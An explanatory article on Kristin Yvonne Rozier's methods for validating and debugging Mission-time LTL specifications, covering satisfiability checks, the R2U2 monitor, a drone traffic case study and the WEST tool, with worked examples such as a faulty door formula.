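# Kristin Yvonne Rozier's tools for validating and debugging temporal-logic specifications

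## What a temporal-logic specification says and how it can be wrong

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events, such as "the train's doors stay shut until the train stops" or "the valve closes within five seconds of an alarm." Engineers use it in formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies mathematical proof and exhaustive search to the design of hardware and software. Once an engineer has written a requirement as a temporal-logic formula, a program can check whether a design satisfies it. It is harder to automate checking whether the formula matches what the engineer meant, because that intention exists only in someone's head or in English prose.

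Kristin Yvonne Rozier works on that problem. According to her Iowa State University profile page, *Kristin Yvonne Rozier*, she heads the university's Laboratory for Temporal Logic and earlier spent 14 years as a research scientist at NASA. Her group develops ways to write, check and monitor formal requirements for aircraft, spacecraft and other systems whose failure could kill people or end a mission.

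### The formula and the model

A formal check needs two inputs, a specification and a system model. The specification describes required behaviour, usually as a formula, and the model describes how the system works. Rozier (2016) distinguishes the two in *Specification*, which calls specification the biggest bottleneck in formal methods. For an automatic door, the model might list the positions of the door, the states of the motor and the button, and every possible move from one combination to the next. The specification might be one line: whenever someone gives the command, the door opens within three steps.

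Verification checks whether the model, or the finished system, satisfies the specification, while validation checks whether the specification matches what its author intended. (Models need validating too, but the concern here is formulas.) The best-known verification technique is model checking, in which a program searches all the behaviours the model permits for one that breaks the specification. If the program finds such a behaviour, it prints it as a counterexample.

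When a model checker returns a counterexample, an engineer who examines it may notice that the behaviour is fine and the formula is wrong. A successful run gives the engineer no such behaviour to examine. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, point out that a positive answer guarantees that the model satisfies the specification, but the system may still lack the behaviour its designers wanted. Their example is the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request. A model in which nobody ever makes a request satisfies this requirement, so the model checker correctly reports success, but the result provides no information about grants.

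Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025) write in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions* that verification results are "only as trustworthy as their input specifications". Rozier calls this "garbage in, garbage out".

Some techniques use no model, so their results depend entirely on the formula. In runtime verification, a monitor watches the real system as it runs and raises an alarm when the system violates a specification. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, give the example of a monitor that aborts an otherwise successful mission to Mars because its specification is incorrect. In synthesis, a program constructs a system directly from the specification, so any mistakes in the specification are built into the system.

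### From LTL to MLTL

The formulas in this work are built from atomic propositions, basic statements such as "the door is open" that are true or false at each moment. Time is divided into discrete timesteps, numbered from 0. A trace is one possible history of the system and records which atomic propositions are true at each timestep. A formula is true or false on each trace, and its meaning is the set of traces on which it is true.

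Linear Temporal Logic, or LTL, combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few temporal operators. G p means p is true at every timestep from now on. F p means p is true now or at some later timestep. X p means p is true at the next timestep. LTL traces are infinite and LTL operators have no deadlines, so the formula G(cmd implies F open) is true on a trace where the door opens a million timesteps after the command.

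Aerospace requirements tend to have deadlines, and missions have a finite length. Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) therefore attaches to each temporal operator an interval [a,b] of whole numbers, with 0 ≤ a ≤ b and both ends included, and its formulas apply to finite traces. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone with half an hour of battery life, whose mission length is known in advance. The interval bounds count generic units of time, so an engineer can reuse a formula by reading them as clock ticks on one platform and seconds on another.

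*Mission-time LTL (MLTL) Formula Validation Via Regular Expressions*, by Elwing, Gamboa-Guzman and colleagues, introduced WEST, the group's tool for exploring formulas. The paper defines the four operators as follows.

| Formula | Name | True on a trace when |
|---|---|---|
| F[a,b] p | Finally, or Future | the trace has more than a timesteps, and p is true at some timestep from a to b |
| G[a,b] p | Globally | the trace has at most a timesteps, or p is true at every timestep from a to b |
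| p U[a,b] q | Until | the trace has more than a timesteps, q is true at some timestep i from a to b, and p is true at every timestep from a to i−1 |
| p R[a,b] q | Release | the trace has at most a timesteps, or q is true at every timestep from a to b, or p is true at some timestep j from a to b−1 and q is true at every timestep from a to j |

Here p and q can be whole formulas. In that case, "p is true at timestep i" means that p is true on the trace left after deleting the first i timesteps. So any interval inside p is counted from timestep i, not from the start of the mission.

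A four-timestep trace from *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these definitions. In it, p alone is true at timestep 0, both p and q at 1, q alone at 2, and p alone at 3. On this trace, F[0,3] q is true, and G[0,3] p is false because p fails at timestep 2. The formula p U[0,3] q is true because q first holds at timestep 1 and p holds at timestep 0. Release is the least familiar of the four operators. The formula p R[1,3] q requires q to stay true up to and including the first timestep in the interval where p is true, after which q may be false. Both are true at timestep 1, so the formula is true even though q fails at timestep 3.

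Some of the operators can be written in terms of others. F[a,b] p is the same as "true U[a,b] p", G[a,b] p is the same as "not F[a,b] not p", and Release translates just as directly into Until. Kosaian and colleagues proved these equivalences in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof.

### Two traps in the definitions

Suppose a vehicle has to hold its brake until the ground crew signals, and the signal comes between timesteps 2 and 5. An engineer might write this as brake U[2,5] signal. But the formula is also true if the brake is off at timesteps 0 and 1, on at 2 and 3, and the signal arrives at 4. MLTL's Until constrains its left-hand side only inside the interval, so the vehicle can roll for the first two timesteps. If the signal arrives at timestep 2, the formula is true even if the brake is never on.

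Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), an older relative of MLTL, has a stricter Until, in which the left-hand side must be true from timestep 0. Li and colleagues consider the MLTL version more user-friendly for specification writers, though an engineer who learned MTL first may disagree. The difference doesn't reduce the expressive power of either logic. In MLTL, an engineer can express the stricter meaning by writing G[0,1] brake and (brake U[2,5] signal).

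The other trap concerns traces that stop early. On any trace with five timesteps or fewer, G[5,8] p is true and F[5,8] p is false, regardless of p, because the trace ends before timestep 5. This follows from defining G as "not F not". F requires a timestep in the interval at which its condition holds, and a short trace has no such timestep, so F[5,8] not p is false and G[5,8] p is true. The logic is consistent, but an engineer who checks such a G formula against a truncated log file will get a pass. Even the group's own writing contains a small error of this kind. Elwing and colleagues leave out the "next" operator X on the ground that F[1,1] and G[1,1] both express it, but the two differ on a trace with a single timestep, where F[1,1] p is false and G[1,1] p is true.

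Published definitions differ when a trace ends in the middle of an interval. *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, the documentation page for the group's runtime monitor R2U2, restricts Until and Release to timesteps that exist in the trace. Elwing and colleagues include no such restriction, and neither do Kosaian and colleagues, whose Isabelle definition makes an atomic proposition false after the trace ends. If a trace has two timesteps and p is true at both, G[0,3] p is true under the R2U2 definition but false under the Isabelle definition. Yet G[2,3] p is true on the same trace under the Isabelle definition. For Finally, Globally and Until, the definitions agree whenever the trace reaches the end of every interval in the formula, so that disagreement is harmless as long as people check the length of their traces.

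The definitions of release also differ on long traces. Elwing and colleagues require q to be true up to and including the timestep at which p becomes true, but under the definition on the R2U2 page, q can already be false at that timestep. On a four-timestep trace with p true and q false at timestep 0, p R[0,3] q is therefore true under the R2U2 definition and false under Elwing and colleagues' definition, whatever happens afterwards.

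### A door that never opens

The requirement for the automatic door, that it opens within three steps whenever someone gives the command, becomes this formula for a mission in which commands can come at timesteps 0 to 10:

G[0,10](cmd implies F[0,3] open)

The formula is true if, at each timestep from 0 to 10, either there is no command or the door is open at that timestep or one of the next three. After a command at timestep 10, the door may open as late as timestep 13, so evaluating the formula requires a trace of fourteen timesteps.

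Now suppose the engineer types F where G belongs:

F[0,10](cmd implies F[0,3] open)

The two formulas look almost the same, and a tired reader could miss the difference. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the implication holds at any timestep without a command. The faulty formula needs it to hold at just one timestep between 0 and 10, so a single timestep without a command is enough to make the formula true. Suppose a trace has the command only at timestep 2, and the door stays shut throughout. The correct formula is false on this trace because the implication fails at timestep 2, but the faulty one is true because nobody gave the command at timestep 0.

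The faulty formula enforces almost none of the requirement. Two atomic propositions over fourteen timesteps give 2^28, or 268,435,456, possible traces. The correct formula is false on about 62.6 million of them, while the faulty formula is false on only eight. A trace violates the faulty formula only if the command is on at every timestep from 0 to 10 and the door is shut at all fourteen timesteps. The command can be either on or off at timesteps 11, 12 and 13, which gives the eight combinations.

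If the command is a brief press of a button, none of those eight traces will occur. A model checker would then approve every door controller, including one with the motor disconnected, and a runtime monitor would report no violation when passengers pressed the button.

Other mistakes are easier to catch. If the engineer had kept the G but written "and" instead of "implies", the formula would require a command at every timestep from 0 to 10. Almost any realistic model would violate it, and the counterexample would show an idle door with nobody near it, which should make the engineer suspect the formula. Verification tends to expose overly strict formulas like this one, but not overly weak ones, which give false assurance.

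Even the correct formula fixes details that the English sentence left open. It counts the timestep of the command as within the three steps. It is true if the door was already open and stayed open, because the atomic proposition describes a position, not a movement. It does not apply to commands after timestep 10. These choices may all be fine, but someone who knows the door has to check them.

### Where engineers use MLTL

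MLTL first appeared as the input language of R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. R2U2 is a runtime verification engine that takes a set of MLTL formulas, follows a system's data as the system operates and reports whether each formula holds. Rozier describes its use on NASA's Swift and DragonEye unmanned aircraft, where her group combined the monitors with probabilistic reasoning about the aircraft's health. Engineers can also write requirements in structured English in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, and obtain MLTL formulas from them.

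Kosaian and colleagues list more than a dozen applications of MLTL. NASA used it to specify how monitors in the knee of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, should tell one fault from another. The most prominent adopter was the team behind the Vehicle System Manager for NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes that software as the top level of the station's control hierarchy, responsible for mission timelines, resources, faults and vehicle control. According to Kosaian and colleagues, the team surveyed verification tools and their languages at length before choosing MLTL to formalise its English requirements, and also ran R2U2.

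NASA has since turned away from Gateway. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026), it ordered work on the station's habitation module to stop in April 2026 and is now converting the module into three demonstration missions for the lunar surface. The Gateway project is therefore good evidence that a NASA team with a free choice preferred MLTL, but not that MLTL specifications have worked aboard an operating station. Who wrote the formulas also matters. Elwing and colleagues surveyed the projects completed by the time of their paper and observe that specialists in formal methods research carried out all of them.

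## Satisfiability checks and the argument that specification is the bottleneck, 2007–2021

In 2007 Rozier and Vardi proposed that model-checking tools test every LTL specification before anyone relies on it, by checking whether at least one trace makes the formula true and at least one makes it false. This is the easiest way to catch a bad formula. Every system fails a formula that is false on all traces and satisfies one that is true on all traces, so neither can be what an engineer meant.

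A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, and valid if every trace does. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, one procedure can check both properties. The full sanity check applies this procedure to each formula, to its negation, and to the conjunction (logical "and") of all the formulas for a system.

The conjunction matters because two sensible formulas can contradict each other. Suppose p means "the heater is on", and one engineer writes G[0,10] p while a colleague writes F[0,5] not p. Each formula is satisfiable, and so is its negation. But the first requires the heater to be on at every timestep from 0 to 10, and the second requires it to be off at some timestep from 0 to 5, so no trace satisfies both. This conflict is easy to see between two short formulas, but much harder to see among a hundred formulas written by several people.

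Valid formulas can also look like reasonable requirements. Rozier and Vardi's example is G(b1 implies F b2), where b1 and b2 are logically equivalent, such as "the door is open" and "the door is not shut". F includes the present timestep, so b2 is already true whenever b1 is, and every system satisfies the formula.

Even specialists make mistakes with implications like this one. In *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, Rozier and Vardi write that the same formula is unsatisfiable if b2 is a contradiction. But a trace on which b1 is never true satisfies the formula, so a contradictory b2 makes it unsatisfiable only if b1 can never be false.

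### Running the check with a model checker

An existing model checker can test satisfiability if it is given a model that allows every possible trace, because it already searches for a trace that violates a formula. Rozier and Vardi call such a model universal. With two atomic propositions, the universal model allows any of the four combinations of true and false at each timestep.

To test whether a formula f is satisfiable, the engineer asks the model checker to verify "not f" against the universal model. A counterexample is a trace on which f is true, so f is satisfiable. If the search finds no counterexample, no trace satisfies f. To test whether "not f" is satisfiable, the engineer asks the model checker to verify f.

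The answers are useful only if they are correct, and many tools gave wrong answers in 2006, when Rozier and Vardi ran their experiments. Model checkers for LTL translate a formula into an automaton, a graph whose infinite paths represent the traces that satisfy the formula. Explicit-state tools build this graph one state at a time, and it can be exponentially larger than the formula. Symbolic tools instead use Boolean expressions to describe sets of states.

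Rozier and Vardi compared three symbolic tools with essentially every publicly available explicit translator, using the model checker SPIN as the search engine for the translators. They tested random formulas, formulas built from repeating patterns, and formulas describing a binary counter. Each counter formula is true on exactly one trace. Over many thousands of formulas, they found no wrong answers from the symbolic tools and at least one from every explicit tool. Most explicit tools also ran out of time or crashed before the counters reached ten bits.

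Nobody had an independent set of correct answers for the random formulas, so Rozier and Vardi scored results against the verdict of the symbolic tools, which always agreed with one another. An error common to all the symbolic tools would have gone unnoticed on these formulas. The counter formulas are better evidence because their single satisfying trace is known in advance.

Speed was the next problem, since checking a conjunction means checking one very large formula. In 2011 Rozier and Vardi tried 30 ways of encoding an LTL formula for a symbolic model checker. They combined two ways of normalising the formula, two kinds of automaton, two kinds of transition rule and six ways of ordering the variables, leaving out the combinations that do not work. One new idea was a "sloppy" transition rule. In the standard encoding, each bookkeeping variable is true if and only if its subformula is. The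 sloppy rule keeps only one direction of this equivalence, which often takes less memory to represent.

No encoding was best overall, and Rozier and Vardi could not predict from a formula's operators which would perform best. Their tool PANDA therefore runs several at once and stops when the first one finishes. On one family of counter formulas, the standard tool CadenceSMV stopped at 10,240 states, while PANDA reached 491,520.

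The preference for symbolic tools has held up less well than the satisfiability check itself. Li, Zhu, Vardi and colleagues later built an explicit method on top of a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be true. In *SAT-based explicit LTL reasoning and its application to satisfiability checking*, they found that it significantly outperformed the existing methods.

### One error caught, and one missed

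In *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, Zhao and Rozier (2012) used the check on a NASA design for automated air traffic control. Several systems in the design divide the work of keeping aircraft apart. One of them, TSAFE, handles conflicts predicted less than three minutes ahead. One formula required every TSAFE alert to end eventually.

This formula passed the satisfiability check when tested alone. But the model also contained a fairness constraint, which limits the traces considered to those on which a given condition keeps recurring. Here the condition was "no TSAFE alert", which meant that every alert had to end, so the formula could not fail however badly the design behaved. Zhao and Rozier found the problem only after they added fairness constraints to the satisfiability check, and they replaced the constraint with a weaker one. Each check took less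 than a minute.

They found another mistake by the more familiar method of reading a counterexample. They had specified that an aircraft under TSAFE's control never carries out a command from the human controller. The model checker returned a trace in which the controller sends a command, the controller hands over the aircraft, and the pilot then carries out the command. The design allows this because a later TSAFE command would override the earlier one. After the formula was corrected, the model checker found a real flaw in the design. TSAFE could take over an aircraft without sending it anything, which left the controller's outdated command in force, so the designers added a "hold current route" message.

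The check can find errors in real projects, but it flags only formulas that are true on all traces or on none. It therefore misses the error in the faulty door formula, F[0,10](cmd implies F[0,3] open). Any trace with no command at some timestep from 0 to 10 satisfies this formula, and eight traces violate it, so the formula and its negation are both satisfiable. The faulty formula also doesn't conflict with the correct one, because every trace that satisfies the correct formula satisfies the faulty one too.

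In her 2016 paper, Rozier describes three other checks. Vacuity checking tests whether some part of a formula has no effect on whether the model satisfies it. Realizability checking tests whether any system could satisfy the formulas whatever its environment does, and requires far more computation. Coverage checking tests whether the formulas together address all of the system's behaviour, though researchers have defined "all" in several ways.

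Vacuity checking would catch the faulty door formula if the engineer had a realistic model in which people press the button briefly. Replacing "F[0,3] open" with "false" leaves the formula true on every trace of that model, so the door does not affect the verdict. But a team that writes formulas for a runtime monitor may not have a model.

### The 2016 bottleneck argument

Rozier organises her case that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" around four questions:

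- Where will specifications come from? People can write them, or software can extract them from English documents or existing code, but early in a design there is no code.
- How can a team measure their quality, and know when it has written enough of them?
- How should engineers use them from early design through to monitoring in operation?
- How should engineers organise them so that others can search and reuse them? Her group was trying out a graph database.

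Rozier cites air traffic control projects as evidence of how long it takes to prepare the inputs for model checking. In the project with Zhao, this took over 100 person-hours, while the model checking took less than 10 hours. A larger study for NASA compared 1,620 possible designs. Preparing its inputs took over 1,000 person-hours, and the model checker then averaged about five minutes per design, or 135 machine-hours in total.

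These hours cover all the inputs, including models, and the available breakdown suggests that the models took the larger share of the time. Zhao and Rozier report about 100 person-hours of interviews with system architects and, separately, about three person-months building two versions of the model. The 1,620-design study's team also considered modelling the most expensive part of its process. The figures support the claim that people spend longer preparing a verification than computers spend running it, but they don't show that writing formulas takes longer than building models.

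Rozier also argues, independently of the hours involved, that specification will be harder to automate than modelling. Synthesis may one day take over much of the modelling, but it still needs a formula, and no comparable technique supplies one. She calls this missing technique "LTL Genesis".

Rozier's claim that validation and further analysis of the 1,620 designs took far less time than specification holds only for elapsed time. She writes that the analysis took "several hours per pair" of model and specification set. At three hours per pair, that would be 4,860 machine-hours, well above the 2,000 person-hours she gives for preparing the inputs to all the analyses. In the study itself, the slowest steps finished within an hour for most designs and took several hours for only about 10% of them. Counting a full hour for the first group and three for the second gives roughly 1,900 machine-hours,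 about the same as the human effort. The team had a cluster with 72 processor cores, so at one design per core the whole job would take little more than a day.

Rozier also cites an estimate that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, while all but 3.5% are found in the later stages of integration and testing. Removing a fault at acceptance or in operation costs an estimated 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early. But early design faults can include bad choices of architecture and misunderstood interfaces, and the estimate doesn't separate these from errors in requirements, let alone errors in temporal-logic formulas.

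The most direct test of "garbage in, garbage out" would be to count the verifications that gave a false result because a formula was wrong. Neither the hours nor the fault figures include such a count. Rozier claims that the bottleneck is not only one of effort. She says that extracting specifications can be "an insurmountable hurdle" and that measuring their quality remains largely an open problem. She supports these claims with experience at NASA but gives no numbers.

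That experience suggests a somewhat different diagnosis, that the main problem is missing specifications, which leave debugging tools with no formula to check. According to Rozier, some critical systems never get what her field would call a formal set of requirements, and some projects define theirs only during testing. Other documents mix system descriptions, rules for the system's behaviour and legal justification, sometimes in one sentence.

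Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, note that engineers have begun to use language models to translate English requirements into temporal logic, and that people still have to supervise the results closely. Language models may make first drafts easier to produce, and if they do, more of the effort will go into checking whether the drafts are correct.

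### Extending the check to MLTL

Because MLTL's time bounds are finite, a formula can be checked for satisfiability by writing out every timestep. G[2,3] F[0,1] p, for instance, becomes "(p at 2 or p at 3) and (p at 3 or p at 4)". But an interval such as [0,1000000] takes only a few characters to type and a million timesteps to write out. Li, Vardi and Rozier proved that MLTL satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, so computer scientists believe it is harder than LTL satisfiability, which is in PSPACE.

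They also built several checkers. One translates the formula into LTL for existing solvers, one produces input for a symbolic model checker, and one uses first-order logic, in which the example above becomes "for every t from 2 to 3, there is a u from t to t+1 at which p is true". Larger bounds change the numbers in that sentence but don't make it longer. According to Melani and colleagues' summary of the results, the model-checker version does well on short intervals, and the first-order version, which uses the solver Z3, scales better to long ones.

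Melani and colleagues have since developed a competing method that builds a tree of possible cases as time advances and skips stretches in which no new constraint appears. They compared it with the first-order encoding on Li, Vardi and Rozier's benchmarks, and with other encodings on further requirements, some from an industrial partner. Their method performed better in many cases.

They illustrate the problem with two requirements for a railway system, where a is an angle:

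G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80)

G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 implies G[20,40] (a < 60))

The conflict between these formulas is hard to see. The first formula implies that a reaches 80 at least once in every run of 16 timesteps that starts between timesteps 8 and 55, so a reaches 80 at some timestep s between 10 and 25. By the second formula, a then stays below 60 from s+20 to s+40. But the first formula requires a to reach 80 during the first 16 of those 21 timesteps.

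The example uses Signal Temporal Logic, whose formulas can contain numerical comparisons. In MLTL, "a ≥ 80" and "a < 60" would be two unrelated atomic propositions. An MLTL checker would accept a trace on which both are true at once and report that the two requirements are compatible. To find the conflict, the engineer must add a formula that prevents both from being true at once.

### Debugging 124 specifications for drone traffic

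In *Integrating runtime verification into an automated UAS traffic management system*, Hammer, Cauwels and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the group using its checks on MLTL specifications. They wrote 124 specifications for an experimental system that manages drone traffic, covering the drones, their ground stations and a central cloud server. The data came from a 42-minute test with 20 simulated drones and from the flight log of a real unmanned helicopter. The team had hoped to run the R2U2 monitor during the test, but instead ran it on the recordings afterwards.

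To decide what to specify, they went through six categories, including the range of values a sensor can return, how fast a value can change, and the order in which commands should occur. They also required every variable to appear in at least one formula. Many of the resulting specifications are things a human controller would take for granted, such as that latitude lies between −90 and 90 degrees.

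They kept the formulas short by grouping similar signals into one proposition, such as "every drone is inside the permitted airspace". With this grouping, the cloud server needed 42 specifications. The paper's formula gives 802 for 20 drones without grouping. However, a grouped alarm doesn't show which drone caused it.

The team then validated the formulas in three ways. They used logged data to check how raw sensor readings became true-or-false propositions. They ran Li, Vardi and Rozier's satisfiability checker on each formula, its negation, and the conjunction of all the formulas. Finally, they ran R2U2 on the logged data, and where a formula held throughout, they inserted faults into the data to test whether the monitor would detect them.

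Hammer and colleagues report no errors found by the satisfiability check. This isn't surprising, because many of the formulas are as simple as "these two propositions are true for four timesteps", which is neither valid nor unsatisfiable, and the checker doesn't detect numerical conflicts between propositions. The recordings revealed more problems. One specification exposed a fault in the traffic system, where a data-translation error had produced flight plans that ended before they started. Others gave verdicts that flickered when a transmission dropped out or a sensor was noisy, so the team wrapped the conditions in G[0,3]. About two-thirds of the 124 specifications contain this filter.

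The team reported that the filter eliminated false positives and only slightly delayed the detection of real faults, and that they preferred missing a fault to raising a false alarm. The definition of G does not fit that description. If a drone's latitude is within limits at every timestep except timestep 10, then G[0,3] "within limits" is false at timesteps 7 through 10, so a single bad reading produces four violations instead of one. G[0,3] does suppress a single good reading in the middle of a fault, as in the team's latitude test, where a transmission was dropped during an inserted fault.

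The operator F[0,3] ignores a single bad reading because it is false only when four readings in a row are out of limits. The formula that Hammer and colleagues list for changes in air pressure is equivalent to this, but their latitude formulas use G. A satisfiability checker accepts both versions and both negations. To tell them apart, someone has to run the monitor on a recording with one bad reading or look at the traces each formula allows.

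## WEST and how it lists every behaviour a formula allows, 2023

Li and colleagues' satisfiability solver checks whether any trace satisfies an MLTL formula, but it doesn't help an engineer judge whether the right traces do. Elwing and colleagues found no tool for MLTL that helped with that judgement, so they wrote WEST and presented it at the Integrated Formal Methods conference in November 2023.

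WEST takes a formula and returns a description of every trace that satisfies it. Elwing and colleagues compare the result to a truth table, which shows when a statement such as "p or q" is true. The table grows with the number of timesteps, so three atomic propositions over four timesteps need twelve columns and 4,096 rows. WEST keeps only the rows where the formula is true and combines as many of them as it can.

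### Traces as strings

WEST numbers the atomic propositions p0, p1, p2 and so on. It writes each timestep as a block of digits, one per proposition, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and puts commas between timesteps. In the trace 10,01, only p0 is true at timestep 0 and only p1 at timestep 1.

A third symbol, S, stands for either value. A string of 0s, 1s and Ss is called a trace regular expression and represents a set of traces. Wang and colleagues give the example S00,0S0, which matches four traces because it has two Ss. The regular expressions programmers use can repeat a pattern any number of times, but WEST's don't need to, because all the traces it lists for a formula have the same length.

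WEST outputs a list of these strings, one per row. A trace satisfies the formula if it matches at least one row. WEST needs three operations to build the list.

**Union** ("or") puts two lists together.

**Intersection** ("and") compares every row of one list with every row of the other, one place at a time. Where one row has S, the result takes the other row's symbol. If one has 0 where the other has 1, no trace can match both, so WEST drops the pair. If one row is shorter, WEST first adds all-S timesteps to its end. For example, to intersect S1 with 1S,1S, it pads S1 to S1,SS and gets 11,1S.

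WEST keeps the lists short by merging rows. If two rows differ in exactly one place, WEST replaces them with a single row that has S in that place, so 00,01 and 00,00 become 00,0S. It repeats this until no such pair is left.

### A rule for each operator

WEST begins by moving every "not" inward until it applies only to atomic propositions. "Not G[0,3] p1", for example, becomes "F[0,3] not p1". It then lists the behaviours that each of the smallest parts of the formula allows and combines the lists, working outward.

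| Formula | List that WEST builds |
|---|---|
| p0 | one row with 1 in the place for p0 and S elsewhere |
| not p0 | one row with 0 in the place for p0 and S elsewhere |
| f or g | the union of the lists for f and g |
| f and g | the intersection of the lists for f and g |
| F[a,b] f | the union of the lists for f delayed by a, a+1, …, b timesteps |
| G[a,b] f | the intersection of those same delayed lists |
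| f U[a,b] g | the union, for each i from a to b, of the lists for "f from a to i−1, and g at i" |
| f R[a,b] g | the list for G[a,b] g, together with, for each i from a to b−1, the list for "g from a to i, and f at i" |

To delay a list by i timesteps, WEST puts i timesteps of Ss in front of every row.

The formula's computation length, the number of timesteps needed to reach the end of every interval, determines the length of the rows. An atomic proposition has length 1. A formula joined by "and" or "or" has the length of its longer part. F[a,b] f and G[a,b] f add b to the length of f, so the door formula G[0,10](cmd implies F[0,3] open) needs 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 timesteps.

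For Until and Release, Elwing and colleagues shortened the rule that earlier work had used. The old length for f U[a,b] g was b plus the larger of the two parts' lengths. The new one subtracts 1 from the length of f before comparing them:

length(f U[a,b] g) = b + max(length(f) − 1, length(g))

The subtraction is safe because g must become true by timestep b and f only has to hold before that, so the value of f at timestep b never matters. The same rule works for Release. For (G[0,3] p) U[0,5] q, the old rule gives nine timesteps and the new one gives eight. With two atomic propositions, removing that timestep leaves a quarter as many possible traces.

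Elwing and colleagues proved by hand that the list is exact for traces of the computation length. WEST doesn't list shorter traces, so an engineer won't learn from it that a G formula can pass on a truncated log.

### Working through an Until formula

The formula p0 U[0,2] p1 has two atomic propositions and a computation length of three. The rule for Until gives one row for each timestep at which p1 might fulfil the Until.

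- At timestep 0, p1 must be true and p0 doesn't matter. The row is S1, padded to S1,SS,SS.
- At timestep 1, p1 must be true, and p0 must be true at timestep 0. Intersecting 1S with SS,S1 and padding gives 1S,S1,SS.
- At timestep 2, p1 must be true, and p0 must be true at timesteps 0 and 1. The row is 1S,1S,S1.

Every pair of rows differs in more than one place, so WEST can't merge any of them, and these three rows are the output.

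The rows overlap, so adding their sizes would count some traces more than once. The first row matches 32 of the 64 possible traces. The second matches 16, but p1 is already true at timestep 0 on half of these, so it adds 8. The third adds only the two traces that match 10,10,S1. The formula is therefore true on 42 traces.

The same method reveals the problem with "brake U[2,5] signal", the formula that lets a vehicle roll for two timesteps. WEST produces four rows for it, and all four start with SS,SS, which shows that the formula doesn't constrain the brake or the signal in the first two timesteps.

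### A formula from a robot's knee

The WEST tutorial uses the formula (p0 and G[0,3] p1) implies p2, which comes from *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* by Kempa, Zhang and colleagues. They were trying to diagnose a fault in the knee of NASA's space station robot. A position sensor sometimes started up with a reading about 120 degrees off. The control system couldn't distinguish this from a dangerously high force on the joint, so the robot froze until ground controllers worked out the cause.

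In the robot's version, p0 is a fault signal from the joint's encoder, a separate device that measures rotation. The proposition p1 means the encoder agrees with the second position sensor, and p2 means the first position sensor is wrong.

The formula is equivalent to "p0 is false, or p1 is false at some timestep from 0 to 3, or p2 is true". WEST gives it six rows:

- 0SS,SSS,SSS,SSS
- S0S,SSS,SSS,SSS
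- SSS,S0S,SSS,SSS
- SSS,SSS,S0S,SSS
- SSS,SSS,SSS,S0S
- SS1,SSS,SSS,SSS

The third symbol in each block is the value of p2. Only the last row fixes it, and only at timestep 0. A trace violates the formula if it matches none of the rows, which happens when p0 is true at timestep 0, p1 is true at all four timesteps, and p2 is false at timestep 0. These traces are written as 110,S1S,S1S,S1S. The string has six Ss, so 64 of the 4,096 traces violate the formula.

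On the trace 110,010,010,011, p0 is true at the start, p1 is true throughout, and p2 becomes true only at timestep 3. The formula is false on this trace because p2 is false at timestep 0, but an engineer could easily expect it to be true. Kempa and colleagues explain that they required a condition to persist before the monitor reports a fault, to avoid false alarms. An engineer might take this to mean that p2 must be true at timestep 3, once p1 has held throughout. The monitor's behaviour makes this confusion more likely, since it may have to wait until timestep 3 to give its verdict on timestep 0.

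WEST could have caught that misreading, but not this specification's actual problems. Kempa and colleagues had planned to trust whichever position sensor agreed with the encoder. The formula expressed that plan correctly, but the plan wrongly relied on the encoder. They dropped the specification after a robot on the ground developed the fault and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians.

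The published definition of p1 also contains a slip. The proposition is named "agree", but as printed it is true when the two readings differ by more than 0.01 radians. Correcting the definition would not change WEST's output, because WEST does not take the sensor comparison behind p1 as input.

### Exploring a formula in the interface

WEST has a graphical interface for exploring the rows of Ss. A user can look at the whole formula or one of its subformulas, switch the value of a proposition at a chosen timestep, and see whether the resulting trace still satisfies the formula. The program can also generate a random trace that matches a chosen row, or a random one that violates the formula.

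For checking the robot formula, violating traces are more useful than satisfying ones. Only 32 of the 4,032 satisfying traces would surprise the engineer who expects p2 at timestep 3, compared with 32 of the 64 violating traces. If WEST is equally likely to pick any violating trace, this engineer has a 75% chance of seeing a surprising one within two tries. With random satisfying traces, the engineer would usually have to look at many before finding one.

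The interface also offers backbone analysis. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines the backbone of a Boolean formula as the literals common to all its satisfying assignments, where a literal is a proposition or its negation.

The backbone of an MLTL formula is the set of values at particular timesteps that every satisfying trace shares. It is easy to find in WEST's list, because a value belongs to the backbone exactly when every row has that 0 or 1 in the same place.

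The robot formula has no backbone, but the backbone of its negation has six values, which are the fixed places in 110,S1S,S1S,S1S. The backbone is also a quick test of the brake formula. It doesn't include the brake at timesteps 0 and 1 until the engineer adds "G[0,1] brake and" to the front of the formula.

### How long the lists get

Intersections require the most computation. If a formula f has r rows, G[a,b] f intersects one delayed copy of the list for each timestep in the interval, and the row counts multiply. In the door formula, "cmd implies F[0,3] open" has five rows, and G[0,10] intersects eleven copies of them. Without merging, WEST would have to process 5^11 combinations, or about 48.8 million.

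Elwing and colleagues derived a worst-case bound for both running time and output size:

O(C^(δ^ℓ) · (ℓ+1)^(δ^(ℓ+1)))

Here ℓ is the number of connectives and temporal operators, δ limits the length of the intervals, and C depends on the number of propositions and the size of the time bounds. Because ℓ appears in an exponent of an exponent, each additional operator can raise the size of the list to the power δ. Nested Release operators are the worst case.

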